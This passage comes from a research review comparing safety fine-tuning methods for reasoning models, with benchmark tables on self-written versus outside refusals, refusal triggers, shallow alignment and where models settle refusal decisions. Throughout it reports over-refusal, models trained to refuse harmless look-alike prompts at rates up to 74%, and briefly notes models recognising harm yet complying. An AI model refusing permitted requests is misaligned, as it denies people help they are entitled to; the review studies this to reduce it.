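| Qwen3-4B | 22.58 / 74.47 | 31.64 / 73.93 | 20.36 / 74.62 | 5.05 / 77.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57 / 76.08 | 29.44 / 78.68 | 15.44 / 78.59 | 4.50 / 78.42 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.24 / 53.77 | 45.83 / 53.54 | 47.66 / 52.20 | 42.20 / 57.30 |
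| R1-Distill-7B | 43.73 / 69.18 | 37.97 / 69.30 | 38.02 / 68.19 | 29.46 / 69.61 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.11 / 67.68 | 33.73 / 64.07 | 13.59 / 64.51 | 19.09 / 67.57 |

The models' own responses gave the best safety average in six of the seven cases. The advantage also held for two larger Qwen3 models. On the 32B model, the safety average (lower is better) fell from 19.72 to 5.58 with its own responses but rose to 31.69 with SafeChain.

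R1-Distill-8B is the exception, because training on STAR-1 made it safer than training on its own responses did on all three harmful benchmarks. The difference was clearest on StrongREJECT, where the harmful-response rate was 3.5% with STAR-1 and 26.5% with its own responses. But the model trained on STAR-1 also lost about three points in reasoning and refused 12.0% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 1.6% for the one trained on its own responses.

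The evidence on reasoning is less consistent. Training on the model's own responses led to higher reasoning scores than training on SafeChain or STAR-1 in five cases, but on Qwen3-8B all three datasets appeared to improve reasoning by more than two points. This may be because the starting score was too low. Lee and colleagues measured 85.3% on grade-school mathematics for Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning, while Fu and colleagues measured 95.5%. The 3.5-point gain on R1-Distill-1.5B is also doubtful, because most of it comes from the 2024 AIME, a competition with only 30 problems. Without the AIME, the gain is about 0.8 points.

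Perplexity differed as the theory predicts. Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 1.55 on its own safety data and 7.35 on STAR-1. Yet STAR-1 did not lower the model's reasoning score. A thousand unfamiliar responses may be too few to do much harm when used to train an adapter, so perplexity per token alone does not predict the damage.

### How much of the difference is due to authorship?

Besides having responses from different writers, the datasets differ in size, in how their creators chose the prompts, and in whether the writer was told to refuse.

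That instruction seems to matter more for safety than which model wrote the responses. Lee and colleagues also had the models respond without it, following SafeChain's rule of sampling five responses and keeping the prompt only if all five are safe. If a model responds safely with probability α, the prompt is kept with probability α⁵, which is 77% when α is 0.95 but only 0.03% when α is 0.2. The rule therefore discards nearly all the prompts the model could learn most from. After training on these responses, Qwen3-8B had a safety average of 21.3, slightly worse than its initial 19.57. Replacing SafeChain's responses with the model's own under the same rule improved the average by about 8 points, and adding the instruction improved it by another 17.

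Exchanging data between model families tests more cleanly whether it matters which model wrote the refusals. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B write refusals under the same instruction, then trained each model on the other's. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points in reasoning, compared with half a point when it trained on its own responses. R1-Distill-1.5B also reasoned worse, but its safety average improved by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 when it trained on its own responses. Exchanges between larger models also lowered reasoning every time. Training on another model's refusals therefore seems to damage reasoning even when the other model is no larger, but if the target model is poor at refusing, it can improve safety more than training on its own refusals does.

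Within a family, the pattern is less clear. Responses from larger Qwen3 models did not consistently give Qwen3-0.6B a better balance of safety and reasoning than its own responses did. Data from the 8B model improved both safety and reasoning in R1-Distill-1.5B, though the 1.5B model's own data improved reasoning more for each point of safety.

Another possible bias is that Llama-Guard-3 both filtered the models' own responses and scored harmfulness in the tests. This probably matters little, because the filter rejected only 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful prompts. When Lee and colleagues filtered with WildGuard instead and kept Llama-Guard-3 for scoring, the safety average was 5.05 rather than 4.50. Any harmful responses that Llama-Guard-3 fails to detect would still go uncounted in all the results.

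Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison between SafeChain and self-written responses, drawing on the same prompts, but trained all the weights instead of an adapter. They describe SafeChain's source as a 70-billion-parameter model, while Lee and colleagues describe it as the full DeepSeek-R1, with 685 billion parameters. The table gives averages over five models.

| Measure | Before training | SafeChain | Own responses |
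|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-response rate, three benchmarks | 54.1% | 41.3% | 17.2% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Over-refusal on harmless WildJailbreak prompts | 0.3% | 1.8% | 17.7% |
| Reasoning and programming | 68.3% | 63.8% | 64.8% |

In the rerun, the models' own responses kept their large safety advantage, but their reasoning advantage shrank to one point, and they were ahead on only three of the five. Training on either dataset lowered reasoning scores by several points. The models trained on their own refusals also refused more than a sixth of the harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. Lee and colleagues could not have seen this because they measured over-refusal only on XSTest.

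Training a model on its own refusals can cause much worse over-refusal than that. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. When the training data contained only the model's own refusals, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

Adding harmless prompts with helpful answers reduced over-refusal, and here the source of the answers did matter. In one comparison, over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2% with about 5,000 answers from SafeChain and 5.2% with the model's own answers to nearly the same prompts. The models trained on their own answers gave slightly more harmful responses. A classifier had also checked the models' own answers but not SafeChain's, so López-Ávila and colleagues do not claim that authorship alone explains the difference.

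Imitation is unlikely to explain this result. For harmless prompts, the loss trained the model only to keep its original token probabilities at each point in the text, not to make SafeChain's wording more probable. A more likely explanation is that the model's own answers contain the partial texts it will produce in use, where keeping its old behavior matters most.

### A fixed dataset or fresh responses?

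Online training collects new responses throughout, so they stay typical of the model as it changes. Lee and colleagues tried two online methods on Qwen3-0.6B. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, samples several responses to each prompt and rewards those that the safety classifier rates highly. The other method was on-policy distillation, with the instructed model as the source. They also tried training on the fixed dataset with a KL penalty that keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

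| Method | Safety average | Reasoning average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset of own responses | 29.65 | 43.97 | 3.05 |
| Fixed dataset with KL penalty | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

The hours for the fixed datasets include the time the model took to write the responses. With the KL penalty, the fixed dataset gave the best safety and nearly the same reasoning as the online methods in a fraction of the time. But these results come from a single small model, and a method's speed depends heavily on the software and settings. Online training also does not always remove the safety tax. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports the tax and over-refusal under both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and attributes them partly to shortcuts based on formatting and particular words.

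### Rephrasing the outside refusals

If unfamiliar wording causes the safety tax, the tax should shrink when a model first rephrases the outside refusals in its own words. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, using s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They asked the model to rephrase the reasoning and the final answer of each training example separately. They kept the original text if the new version exceeded 5,000 tokens or mentioned the rewriting task.

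The three datasets had about 1,000 examples each. Before training, the model's average reasoning score was 57.8%, and 38.3% of its responses to harmful prompts were safe.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rephrased | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
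| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rephrasing recovered most of the reasoning lost on DirectRefusal and more than half of that lost on R1-ACT, with little or no loss of safety on average. The largest drop in safety was on DirectRefusal, where safe responses on WildJailbreak fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. A 32-billion-parameter version of the model showed the same pattern. Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal lowered its reasoning score from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original wording and to 60.1% with the rephrased wording.

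Rephrasing may help partly because it breaks up repetition, and not only because it replaces unfamiliar wording. Every example in DirectRefusal has the same one-sentence reasoning, "I should not answer this question!" In one published example, the model changed it only to "For safety, I must not answer this question." Such a small edit does little to make a single sentence more natural, but edits like it across a thousand examples replace one fixed sentence with many different ones. STAR-1 fits this explanation. Its reasoning is long and varied, it did the least damage in its original wording, and it gained only 3.4 points from rephrasing.

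The model may also have stopped reasoning without losing the ability to. After training on the original DirectRefusal data, it solved 10.2% of the problems in a standard mathematics set, down from 81.4%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size without training in long reasoning, solves 19.2%. Lee and colleagues found a similar loss when they trained models on their own responses after removing the reasoning from refusals but not from answers to harmless prompts. Qwen3-4B's average reasoning score fell from 77.2% to 57.8%, although the model had written all of its training data. Qwen3-0.6B lost only two points and became slightly safer.

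Xie and colleagues support their explanation with two further experiments. As they increased the original DirectRefusal data from 100 to 600 examples, the model's accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%, and its solutions to mathematics problems became less similar to those it gave before fine-tuning. When they kept 600 examples and rephrased a growing share of them, from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% and most measures of similarity rose too.

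This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that stops working through problems for any reason will produce solutions that are wrong and unlike its old ones. The second experiment also starts with 600 examples, none rephrased, which appears to be the same setup the first experiment ended with, yet the accuracies are 29.0% and 16.4%. Unless these figures come from different benchmarks, results vary a good deal from run to run.

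The training method also matters. Xie and colleagues trained a compressed form of low-rank adapter on rephrased data and reached 98.7% safe responses with no loss of reasoning. Their comparison with training on the original text is unusable, because the model trained on that text has exactly the same scores as the untrained model on all three refusal benchmarks. But results from Lee and colleagues also suggest that adapters help preserve reasoning. Training on STAR-1 changed reasoning scores by between −3.3 and +2.5 points when they used adapters, while it lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17 points when Xie and colleagues trained all the weights at a higher learning rate. The models also differ, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

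### Ten examples are enough to bring out refusal

Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on only ten examples from each dataset, in the original wording. The table shows the average share of safe responses to harmful prompts, and over-refusal on XSTest.

| Dataset | Safe responses, 10 examples | Safe responses, full dataset | Over-refusal, 10 examples | Over-refusal, full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
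| DirectRefusal | 89.3% | 99.5% | 48.2% | 50.2% |
| STAR-1 | 98.2% | 98.4% | 69.8% | 50.8% |
| R1-ACT | 88.4% | 98.4% | 56.2% | 18.8% |

So few responses can only bring out something the model already had, as with the vectors trained on a single example. Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mainly activates a model's existing knowledge of what to refuse. The success of self-written refusals fits that view, since an instruction could not produce safe refusals in a model that didn't know how to refuse. Lee and colleagues warn that their method may fail for the same reason on base models without safety training.

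Still, the untrained model refused none of the safe XSTest prompts, and ten examples made it refuse about half or more of them. The ten examples therefore activated a broad readiness to refuse, with only a partial ability to tell which requests deserve it. The full R1-ACT dataset caused less over-refusal. It includes 100 harmless requests with helpful answers, whereas the ten examples drawn from it were all harmful requests. A developer who measured only safe responses would see little reason to collect more than ten STAR-1 examples, but training on the full dataset lowered over-refusal by 19 points.

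### When the harmful request is in a picture

Yousaf and colleagues extended the comparison to models that reason about images as well as text. They used Think-in-Safety, a training set with responses from outside models such as DeepSeek-R1. They had each target model write its own responses to the same 4,055 inputs, then trained the model on each set of responses in the same way.

| Measure | Target model | Before training | Outside responses | Own responses |
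|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-response rate under jailbreaks | LLaVA-CoT | 58.1% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| | R1-OneVision | 60.3% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Over-refusal | LLaVA-CoT | 30.7% | 71.7% | 55.9% |
| | R1-OneVision | 33.4% | 69.5% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on ordinary visual tasks | LLaVA-CoT | 61.5% | 61.1% | 62.2% |
| | R1-OneVision | 63.1% | 58.2% | 62.6% |

With the same inputs, training on the models' own responses protected against jailbreaks about as well as training on the outside responses, and produced 11 to 16 points less over-refusal. Over-refusal was still far higher than before training. Part of the over-refusal measure comes from asking the model whether a harmless sentence and image are safe, so it also counts misjudgments that might not lead to a refusal. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem on LLaVA-CoT, where training on the outside responses lowered accuracy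 by only 0.4 points.

Yousaf and colleagues also found that models trained on outside responses moved further from their original weights and produced text to which the original model assigned lower probability. This agrees with the KL account, but it does not show that the greater distance caused the over-refusal. The outside models may have refused more readily themselves, and fine-tuning on their responses would pass on that tendency.

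Getting the models to write suitable refusals was harder when the harmful request appeared as writing inside an image than with text alone. A plain instruction to refuse lowered LLaVA-CoT's harmful-response rate from 55.6% to zero for requests in the text, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% for requests in an image. Two other models also complied more often when the request was in an image.

The researchers therefore split the writing into three steps. The model first reasons about the request under a short safety instruction, then rewrites that reasoning to identify the harm, and finally writes a refusal from the rewritten version. When they combined the guidance into one step, the trained LLaVA-CoT complied with 61.5% of the requests in FigStep, a set of jailbreaks written inside images, compared with 2.0% after the three-step version. The final step's guidance also supplies one of ten stock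 openings, so these refusals are not entirely in the model's own words.

The self-written data did not help on every test. Some harmless test images show something dangerous with a sign that forbids it. On these, LLaVA-CoT refused 71.8% of the time after training on its own responses and 62.0% after training on the outside responses. On BeaverTails-V, another safety benchmark, training LLaVA-CoT on its own responses cut harmful responses from 61.8% to 30.0%, still far above the 1.7% under the jailbreaks in the main tests.

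## Has the model learned to recognise harm or only cues for refusing?

Ten refusals can make a model decline most harmful requests, but also about half of the harmless ones in XSTest. One likely reason is that harmful requests contain a lot of harmless text.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Asking for help and making a video are both harmless, but fine-tuning pairs the whole request with a refusal, and the loss does not identify which words made it harmful. The paper uses the term "refusal triggers" for the harmless cues that a model comes to associate with refusal in this way.

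### Harmless cues that trigger refusal

To extract the triggers, Xue and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each harmful training prompt, then to remove the harmful content and keep everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from a filing cabinet legally and securely. If GPT-4o would not answer the rewritten prompt, they repeated the extraction.

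They then fine-tuned an uncensored version of Llama 3, which had refused only 3.6% of the triggers. After training on refusals alone, it refused every trigger, but it also refused 96% of very loose paraphrases, so it was probably refusing almost everything. A model that also trained on harmless examples refused 71% of the triggers, 64% of versions with one detail missing, and 45% of versions that kept only the general idea. Refusal therefore depended partly on how closely a harmless prompt resembled the harmful training prompts, although 45% is still high for prompts that share so little with them.

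If triggers cause over-refusal, harmless training examples should reduce it most when they contain the same triggers. Xue and colleagues compared 248 examples built from the triggers with about 22,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca. The table shows the results for the uncensored Llama 3.

| Measure | Before training | Refusals and 22,000 generic examples | Refusals and 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
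| Refusal of everyday questions (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refusal of harmless JailbreakBench prompts | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Refusal of grade-school mathematics problems | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refusal of difficult OR-Bench look-alikes | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Compliance with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples reduced over-refusal on every test but made the model slightly less safe. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings over-refusal below its level before training, but this model's over-refusal stayed above that level throughout. They counted refusals by searching for keywords.

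Another comparison helps separate the effect of the examples' similarity from the effects of their number and source. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless examples from the looser paraphrases instead, the model refused 55% to 60% of the Koala questions, about as many as with the generic data. So similarity seems to matter. But the increase from 21% to 55% came from dropping a single detail, and that detail had made little difference to how often the model refused the triggers themselves. Some of the increase may be variation between training runs.

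### How refusal spreads during training

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked how refusal spread from one training step to the next. They fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. The two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts. However, all three models also refused 21% to 34% of the harmless prompts in XSTest that resemble harmful ones.

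Refusal of harmful prompts and of harmless look-alikes rose together throughout training. Training even affected Qwen2.5-1.5B's response to a question about how hurricanes form. In the early and middle stages, the model gave stock refusals a total probability of about 10%. A count of actual refusals would miss this change, because the most likely response was still an answer.

Lu and colleagues explain the spread with an equation for how one training step on a prompt x and response y changes the model's response to another prompt x′:

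Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the token scores for the training prompt. K measures how much a change to the shared parameters that affects the scores for x also affects those for x′. A converts changes in scores into changes in log probability.

Suppose a model has only two parameters and one refusal score per prompt. The gradient of that score is (3, 1) for a harmful request, (3, −1) for a harmless look-alike and (0, 1) for a recipe request. A training step along the harmful request's gradient changes each prompt's score in proportion to the dot product of that gradient and the prompt's own. The dot products are 10, 8 and 1, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the scores rise by 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. The look-alike's score rises 80% as much as the harmful request's, although the look-alike never appeared in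 training.

Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. Harmful prompts and look-alikes were strongly linked from the start, and fine-tuning hardly changed this. This evidence is limited because they measured only the size of K, and a strong link can in principle reduce refusal as well as increase it. They also considered only the first token of the response.

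Lu and colleagues got better evidence by intervening. Before the usual fine-tuning on GPT-4o's refusals, they trained the models to separate the activations of 500 harmful prompts from those of XSTest's 250 harmless look-alikes. This reduced the measured link between the two groups, and the fine-tuning then caused much less over-refusal. On OR-Bench, whose prompts were not used in training, compliance with look-alikes rose from 34% to 71% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59% to 85% for Llama-3-8B, while safety fell by one or two points. The larger models' ordinary answers became somewhat worse, winning about 46% of comparisons against models that had skipped the separation training.

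GPT-4o wrote the refusals in both cases, so the difference cannot come from who wrote them. A model trained on another model's refusals can over-refuse far less if it already represents harmful requests differently from harmless ones that resemble them.

Adding the same look-alikes to the fine-tuning data, with helpful answers, did much less. OR-Bench compliance rose to 53% for Qwen2.5-7B and did not change for Llama-3-8B. Two differences in the data may explain why the 248 matched examples had more success. Xue and colleagues' matched examples made up all of their harmless data, whereas Lu and colleagues mixed 250 look-alikes into 20,000 generic instructions. The matched examples were also derived from the harmful training prompts, while Lu and colleagues' look-alikes came from XSTest and were unrelated to the harmful prompts in their data.

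### Refusals in the model's own words spread too

When López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own refusals of political manipulation, its refusal rate on new requests of this kind rose from 9.5% to 84.8%. Its average rate of unsafe answers on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, which cover much broader kinds of harm, fell from 26.3% to 0.14%. The same run also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 2% to 74%, so a general readiness to refuse explains the drop in unsafe answers just as well as a general disposition against harm learned from a single topic. Since the model wrote these refusals itself, unfamiliar wording cannot be the only cause of over-refusal.

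Another run supports this less favourable explanation. It included harmless prompts with answers from SafeChain and made 12 passes through the data instead of four. The model still refused 79.5% of the political requests, but its over-refusal on XSTest was only 13.2%. Unsafe answers on the broader benchmarks rose back to 18.5%, so most of the apparent transfer to other kinds of harm disappeared when over-refusal fell. López-Ávila and colleagues also filled gaps in the refusal data differently in the two runs, so the harmless answers may not account for the whole change.

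Over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2% with SafeChain's harmless answers and 5.2% with the model's own, but repeating a run with a different random seed changed over-refusal by up to eight points, so this difference is only slightly larger than the noise. The difference was much larger in a second comparison, where some training prompts were paired with refusals the model had originally written for other prompts. Over-refusal was then 25.2% with SafeChain's answers and 4.4% with the model's own.

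López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts to test whether the model could distinguish requests within the same topic. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in carrying out the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the other asks for an argument that its enforcement of the policy was malicious and deserves condemnation. Without harmless examples of this kind in training, the model refused 91.9% of the prompts it was meant to refuse and 32.9% of their harmless counterparts. Adding about 5,000 such examples lowered these rates to 87.7% and 4.2%.

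So Qwen3-8B can learn a fairly precise boundary when the training data has examples on both sides of it. But the improvement did not extend to XSTest. In a similar comparison, the examples reduced refusal of the harmless counterparts from 53.0% to 4.6%, while over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 13.2%. For a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, refusal of the counterparts fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, and over-refusal on XSTest rose slightly.

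The model in these experiments also learned something closer to recognizing requests for persuasion than recognizing harm. Many people would consider a one-sided argument about refugee policy legitimate, and López-Ávila and colleagues describe the line between refusing and complying as a choice for whoever deploys the model.

### Is alignment mostly style?

The idea that this kind of training makes only shallow changes to a model dates from 2023, when Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. They argued that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. Their main evidence was that training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples could turn a base model into a capable assistant.

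Later work has narrowed the claim. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Raghavendra and colleagues that a model's format and style stop improving after about 100 examples, while its reasoning keeps improving with more. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that fine-tuning can do more than bring out existing behavior if the demonstrations are good enough.

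Part of the dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with the length of a computer program. The complexity of a task T at performance level δ is

C(T_δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

and C(T_δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program can use a model with weights θ. The hypothesis then says that for many tasks C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small. The program can contain training examples, new weights or a prompt, so the definition covers all three routes from a response to a change in behavior. In their experiments, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some tasks.

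They did not test refusal, but the definition helps explain the ten-example result. Ten examples make a very short program, which scores well if the task is only to refuse harmful requests but badly if the task also includes answering harmless ones. Whether refusal counts as superficial therefore depends on which task the test uses.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested safety directly. A language model ends with an output layer, a matrix W that converts the final activation h into a score for every possible next token:

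scores = (W + ΔW) h

The researchers kept the rest of a Llama 2 base model fixed and trained only ΔW, so that the model's token probabilities would match those of the aligned chat version. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Harmful-response rate, AdvBench | Grade-school mathematics | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
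| Base model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 84% | 5.8% | 42% |
| Base model with new output layer | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| Chat model | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |

The new output layer matched the chat model's safety score but achieved only about half of its gain in mathematics. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety alignment is largely superficial. The 1,000-example method behind the original hypothesis, by contrast, made the base model less safe.

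The change is "superficial" because it is made in the output layer, but its effect can still depend on processing in earlier layers. The output layer applies the same matrix to every activation, so it can refuse harmful requests and answer mathematics problems only if their activations already differ. The base model must therefore have distinguished them to some extent, and the new layer connected that distinction to refusal. AdvBench contains no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the score does not measure how finely the base model distinguished the two.

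### The first few tokens

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, credit Qi and colleagues (2024) with finding that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens of a response. If the response gets past those tokens without a refusal, the model may go on to answer. Chen and colleagues also found that base and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens, and the new output layer removed nearly all of those differences.

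Lyu and colleagues attribute the concentration to the base model's existing ability to continue a refusal, which leaves training mostly to teach it to begin one. For a token with probability p, supervised fine-tuning pushes the token's score up with a strength of 1 − p. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, and each later word a probability of 0.9 once the refusal has begun, the push is 0.98 on the first word and 0.1 on each of the others.

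They tested this on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, for refusals and harmful answers alike. But it leveled off at around 0.5, which still leaves a push of about 0.5 on later tokens. Their proof assumes probabilities close to 1, so it describes an extreme version of what they measured. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason, which is that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

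A decision that shows in the first few tokens could still rest on a good assessment of the request. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this assessment remains available deep into a response. The researchers took the formatting tokens that normally open the assistant's turn and inserted them partway through the text. Activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless content much more clearly than activations at the tokens the model had generated. This fits the evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, which would let a model represent a text as harmful and still continue it.

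Where the change appears also depends on the format of the training data. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model learns to write an assessment and a decision before it responds. The largest differences between the trained and untrained models appear during the assessment and around the decision, and fade afterward. Refusal training seems to have the most effect wherever the training responses settle the outcome, which in ordinary refusals is the opening.

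### Where reasoning models decide

Reasoning models write a long passage of reasoning in which they can consider a request before refusing or answering. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether this reasoning affects the outcome in four open models. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, they sampled five passages of reasoning, then five responses after each passage. They scored the responses with StrongREJECT, where 0 is a refusal and 1 is full compliance.

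Responses to a prompt vary less when they follow the same reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the average standard deviation was 0.212 across all responses to a prompt, but 0.108 when the reasoning was the same. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the corresponding figures were 0.045 and 0.003. Much of the variation therefore comes from the reasoning, although GPT-OSS-20B's outcomes varied little overall.

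To find where in the reasoning the outcome is settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose, for each of these two models, 32 prompts on which different passages led to opposite outcomes. They cut each passage off after each sentence in turn and had the model complete it ten times from each point. In the distilled model, the completions mostly agreed with one another after the first few sentences, and often after just one. In GPT-OSS-20B, agreement increased more gradually.

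Small differences in the distilled model's opening sentence could reverse the outcome. For one request about identity theft, two openings with nearly the same content led to average scores of 0.00 and 0.98. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe such openings as semantically similar, but their published examples suggest a pattern. All 12 openings that mention a user, a query or someone asking a question scored 0.11 or less, while the 16 that go straight to the task scored between 0.18 and 0.99. The model may have learned to judge a request when its reasoning presents the request as coming from someone else, and otherwise to work on it as a problem. That framing would be a cue for refusing, but it would be in the model's own text instead of the prompt.

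The same openings had broadly similar effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has a different base model but was also trained on text from DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that both target models may have learned the association from the source model's responses.

### Is distillation the cause?

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may explain the contrast with GPT-OSS-20B. A distilled model imitates finished reasoning, so it might learn what deliberation looks like without learning to use it, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning has to find reasoning that earns a reward.

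But the two models also differ in their safety training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B learned from about 800,000 of DeepSeek-R1's responses, with no documented training aimed at safety. GPT-OSS-20B went through deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules and then rewards it for applying them. That procedure begins with supervised fine-tuning, so GPT-OSS-20B also learned partly by imitation. The models also differ in size, as Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge.

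The prompts differ too, because the researchers selected them separately for each model. The published examples for the distilled model include identity theft and fake news meant to cause panic. Those for GPT-OSS-20B include a persuasive post against surrogacy, which is a much more borderline request. Any model might take longer to decide whether to refuse a request like that. The researchers also measured position in the reasoning as a share of the reasoning's length, so in a short passage even a decision made in the first sentence or two would look gradual.

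The transfer between the two DeepSeek models does not answer the question either. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-R1, which may be just as sensitive to its opening sentence. If it is, distillation passed on a weakness that the source model already had. Qwen3-8B also learned from a larger model and would have been another useful comparison, but the sentence-by-sentence analysis did not include it.

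Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, also found early decisions in GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict from the first token of the reasoning whether the model would refuse. Across GPT-OSS-20B and three other reasoning models, the probe's accuracy was up to 88%, with refusals and compliances given equal weight. The token itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the activation. In all four models, different completions rarely led to different outcomes after the first 20% of the reasoning.

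This is compatible with the gradual pattern that Yamaguchi and colleagues observed, because they looked only at prompts on which GPT-OSS-20B's outcome varied, and on most prompts it does not vary. But if a model with extensive reinforcement learning also usually settles the outcome early, early decisions do not require distillation.

Poorly aligned reasoning models may recognise harm and answer anyway. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to estimate how strongly a model's activations point toward refusal. In several such models, the probe's score stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the response. But they trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so it may detect harmful content instead of an intention to refuse. If so, the models recognised the harm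 during their reasoning but did not act on it.

Ri and colleagues also compared reasoning models before and after safety training. This is a better test of the effect of the training responses' source because the model stays the same. Training on outside reasoning made the outcome harder to predict from the first token. After training on the model's own reasoning, the outcome was about as predictable as before, and the reasoning changed the likely outcome less often. If imitating outside text made models decide early, the results should have been the opposite.

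The same experiments show whether training improved the models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A standard measure of this is

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A model that refuses both groups equally often has a d′ of 0, and one that refuses 84% of harmful and 16% of harmless requests has a d′ of about 2. Unlike a refusal rate, d′ does not rise when a model merely becomes readier to refuse everything, provided that its readiness to refuse follows a bell curve of the same width in each group. The table applies it to the refusal rates that Ri and colleagues measured on deliberately difficult prompts. "Own responses" refers to the method of Lee and colleagues.

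| Model | Training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 13.1% | 6.0% | 0.43 |
| | STAR-1 | 59.0% | 45.5% | 0.34 |
| | own responses | 69.1% | 44.6% | 0.63 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | none | 52.7% | 38.5% | 0.36 |
| | STAR-1 | 64.2% | 45.3% | 0.48 |
| | own responses | 59.2% | 40.8% | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | none | 73.5% | 44.9% | 0.76 |
| | STAR-1 | 28.3% | 14.8% | 0.47 |
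| | own responses | 81.2% | 52.3% | 0.83 |

Training on either its own or outside responses made Qwen3-8B far more likely to refuse, but only its own responses made it better at choosing what to refuse, and only slightly. STAR-1's outside responses undid much of GPT-OSS-20B's existing safety, perhaps because they replaced the reasoning about rules that it had learned earlier. Training on the model's own responses raised d′ in all three cases, by between 0.07 and 0.20. These gains are small next to the changes in how often Qwen3-8B refused, and much less impressive than the same method's results on XSTest, where over-refusal stayed close to zero.

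## Does it help if the target model writes and another model grades?

Training the target model on its own responses keeps it close to its usual wording, but those responses can't contain judgment it lacks. A source model's responses can contain that judgment, but in wording unfamiliar to the target model. On-policy distillation combines the two approaches by having the target model write the text and the source model supply token probabilities for it.

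### Grading a response token by token

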